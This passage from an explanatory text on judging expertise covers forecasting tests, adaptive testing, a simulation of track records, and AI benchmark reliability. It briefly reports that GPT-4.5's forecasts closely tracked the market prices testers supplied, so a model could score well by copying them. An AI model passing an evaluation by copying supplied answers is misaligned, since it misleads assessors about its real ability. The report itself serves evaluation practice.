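Few employers can wait for dozens of questions to resolve. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* presents a faster alternative, a one-hour test that combines reasoning tasks with real forecasting questions. Two abilities, using base rates and updating a probability on new evidence, predicted forecasting accuracy even after controlling for general intelligence.

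People who scored in the top 20 percent on the test were about as accurate at forecasting as known superforecasters. But only two-thirds of the superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so an employer who interviewed only the top quarter of scorers would turn away the other third.

Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, worked on making the reasoning part quicker by choosing each task to suit the person, as some university entrance exams do. In their model, a person with skill θ has this expected score on task j, apart from scores at the very top or bottom of the scale:

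expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(βⱼ + αⱼθ)))

Here βⱼ is how easy the task is and αⱼ is how sharply it separates strong people from weak ones. A task that someone will almost certainly pass reveals little about their skill. For a pass-or-fail task, the information is α²p(1 − p), where p is the chance of passing, so a task with a 50 percent chance is over five times as informative as an equally sharp one with a 95 percent chance. The computer therefore estimates the person's skill after each task and picks the most informative task that remains.

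Merkle and colleagues' model treats forecasting ability as a single number. They accept that this is wrong, but they wanted the best one-number summary for predicting accuracy. A test score from when someone applies may also predict accuracy less well over time. In the Good Judgment Project, the correlation between a reasoning test and accuracy was 0.22 on the first 50 questions and 0.10 on the last 50. Mellers and colleagues had wondered whether practice would make up for differences in intelligence, and this result suggests that it partly does.

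### When everyone listens to the best record

A perfect record can do harm if people act on it too soon. Huang, in *Track Records*, simulated a community of scientists who can all see each other's complete and correctly marked records. The scientists are trying to work out how often a coin lands heads, and they consider six possibilities: 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent. At each of 100 steps, every scientist does three things:

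1. Toss the coin once and update on the result, with some random error. Some scientists make larger errors than others throughout.
2. Rank everyone by how well they predicted earlier tosses, and average the beliefs of those at the top. The choosiest scientists consult only the top 5 percent and the least choosy consult the top half.
3. Combine the two, giving weight c to their own result and 1 − c to the others' average. The weight is different for each scientist and can be anything from 0 to 1.

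For any possibility H, the new belief is:

P(H) = c × P(H from own tosses) + (1 − c) × P(H from the others)

Huang compared this community with one in which scientists rank each other in the same way but learn only from their own tosses. On average over 600 runs, the scientists who listened to the best performers ended up less accurate. Their community was also much worse at recognising its experts, since the people consulted most were less reliably the ones with accurate beliefs.

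This happens because the best records after a few tosses are partly luck. Everyone moves towards the beliefs of the lucky few, and after that the records can no longer distinguish people. If the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, the Brier scores of a scientist who says 70 percent and one who says 72 percent differ by only 0.0004 on average. Even if both predicted the same tosses, that gap would take about 8,400 tosses to reach twice its standard error. The gap between Elena and Felix, who said 70 and 40 percent, took about 40 questions to do so.

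When the scientists ignored each other until the 51st toss, listening after that made them much more accurate. They also recognised the experts among them as well as a community whose members never listened to each other, although this ability declined as opinions converged. In another version, half the scientists chose whom to consult at random. This improved both accuracy and recognition, but less than waiting did, because some scientists then listened to people with poor records. Random choice would also be hard to arrange, since each scientist does better by being choosy.

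Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman got more hopeful results from a similar model. Their agents slowly learned from experience whom to consult and how many people to trust. The reliable agents ended up studying the evidence, and the unreliable agents consulted them. Huang's agents can see everybody's record at once and never change how many people they consult, which makes it much easier for early luck to spread.

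The scientists in Huang's simulation also share only their conclusions, not their tosses, so nobody can tell whether a colleague is confident because of evidence or because of what other colleagues said. The Good Judgment Project's best teams talked more than the others, so the simulation is a weak argument against experts sharing what they know and a better one for collecting independent answers before publishing a leaderboard. Records worked well in the community where people kept their own opinions, and an outside assessor can use records without changing what the experts believe.

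### Easy questions and changed conditions

Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project chose which questions to answer, so they could improve their raw Brier scores, where lower is better, by choosing easy ones. Suppose Ines scores 0.06 on questions where people average 0.05, while Jakob scores 0.20 on questions where people average 0.25. Ines has the better raw score, but only Jakob did better than average on the questions he chose. Mellers and colleagues therefore compared each person's score with others' scores on the same question.

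Timing matters for the same reason, because predicting an election is easier the day before than three months earlier. Himmelstein and colleagues used a model that roughly treats each result as a sum:

accuracy = forecaster's skill + easiness of the question + effect of the time left + luck

This raised the correlation between people's records and their accuracy on held-back questions from 0.28 to 0.36 in 2018 and from 0.48 to 0.55 in 2019, compared with correcting for difficulty alone.

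These corrections can't help if the world starts to behave differently. In a large tournament on threats to humanity, superforecasters and specialists estimated how well AI models would do on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). The table gives the probabilities they assigned to the results that models actually achieved, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

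| Benchmark | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters, who had excellent forecasting records, did so more. One possible reason is that good forecasters usually start from past rates of change, which works badly when change speeds up. The probabilities alone can't show whether this happened. The table also doesn't show that superforecasters are poor at unfamiliar subjects in general. Its three questions all depended on the same surprise, and the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

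A record may also depend on help that won't be available next time. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices that the testers gave it. Good Judgment is an interested party, but the figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. A model that copied prices could score very well and still be useless on a question with no market. Testers can check for this by withholding the prices.

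People also adapt to incentives. Among the 2018 volunteers, those who made many forecasts tended to be more accurate later. In 2019, the paid workers had to make at least five forecasts per session to earn their money, and the number of forecasts predicted later accuracy much less well. Himmelstein and colleagues think this may be because everyone was about equally active.

### Asking AI models the same thing again

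Assessors can ask an AI model the same question many times without it remembering its earlier answers. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) used this to test 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions came in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that changed details such as names or layout but needed the same skill.

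The researchers ran every question six times. For each one, they calculated the chance that four runs picked at random from the six would all be correct. If c of the six runs were correct, this is:

[c(c − 1)(c − 2)(c − 3)] / (6 × 5 × 4 × 3)

If one of six answers is wrong, the figure falls to a third, and if two are wrong, it falls to a fifteenth. Multiplying the figures for the four questions in a family gives the chance of getting all 16 answers right.

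The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but on average they had only an 86 percent chance of getting a whole family right. A model with an independent 97 percent chance on each try would get all 16 right only 61 percent of the time. The real models did better because their errors clustered on particular questions.

Repeating the questions would have revealed only part of the problem. Averaged across the 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got right only some of the time, and the other half from questions that it got wrong all six times. Among the 12 best models, most families with any errors had them on just one of the four questions, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. Failing one question was only weakly related to failing its variants. A perfect score on three versions is therefore weaker evidence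 than it may seem that a model will answer a fourth correctly.

Many models shared some of these failures. In one family of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models gave 78 wrong answers in 108 tries on that variant, and only 11 on the other three questions combined. In 8 percent of all wrong answers, the model either answered a familiar version of the question and missed the detail that made this one different, or accepted a false premise.

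Kelly and colleagues built the benchmark from questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the 86 percent doesn't estimate how reliable the models are in everyday use. People got the original questions right 91 percent of the time, and nobody tested them on 16 tries.

The types of question that people found harder tended to be easier for models, with a correlation of −0.64 across 19 types. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models had trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures. An employer can safely assume that a person who solves a hard logic puzzle can also count the mugs on a table, but the same assumption about an AI model may be wrong.

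### Knowing the method or testing more widely

Novak, the radiologist, relied on a letter in the corner of the X-ray. An assessor could have predicted his failure without knowing this, by testing him at more hospitals. Suppose one hospital in five uses portable machines regardless of how ill patients are. A test at ten randomly chosen hospitals would have an 89 percent chance of including at least one of these. Novak would score terribly there, and the assessor would know that he couldn't be trusted everywhere.

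Kelly and colleagues collected embarrassing mistakes by models that people had posted on social media, sorted them into types and wrote new questions of each type. They didn't need to know how the models process images to discover that models miscount objects. Mellers and colleagues compared forecasters' scores across regions and showed that skill in one region extends to another, also without having to explain the skill.

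If an expert makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen cases, an assessor can be 95 percent confident that the expert's error rate on such cases is below about 1 percent. This holds whatever method the expert uses, but only for the population the cases came from.

Supporters of examining the reasoning can reply that no test covers everything. If 20 conditions might affect an expert, and each is either present or absent, there are more than a million combinations. Testing each condition separately takes only 20 tests but would miss a failure that occurs only when two are present together. Someone who knew that Novak looks at the letter would know which conditions to test. They could also predict what would happen with a new machine that prints no letters, before any hospital had bought one.

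However, a theory of someone's method can be wrong or incomplete, and people find this out by testing it. A broad test can also predict failure on a new kind of question without knowledge of the method, if an assessor can obtain examples of that kind and mark the answers. It may also catch problems that nobody had thought of. No such examples exist for a forecast of sea level in 2100, so an assessor needs some idea of how the expert makes that forecast to decide whether success on shorter ones is relevant.
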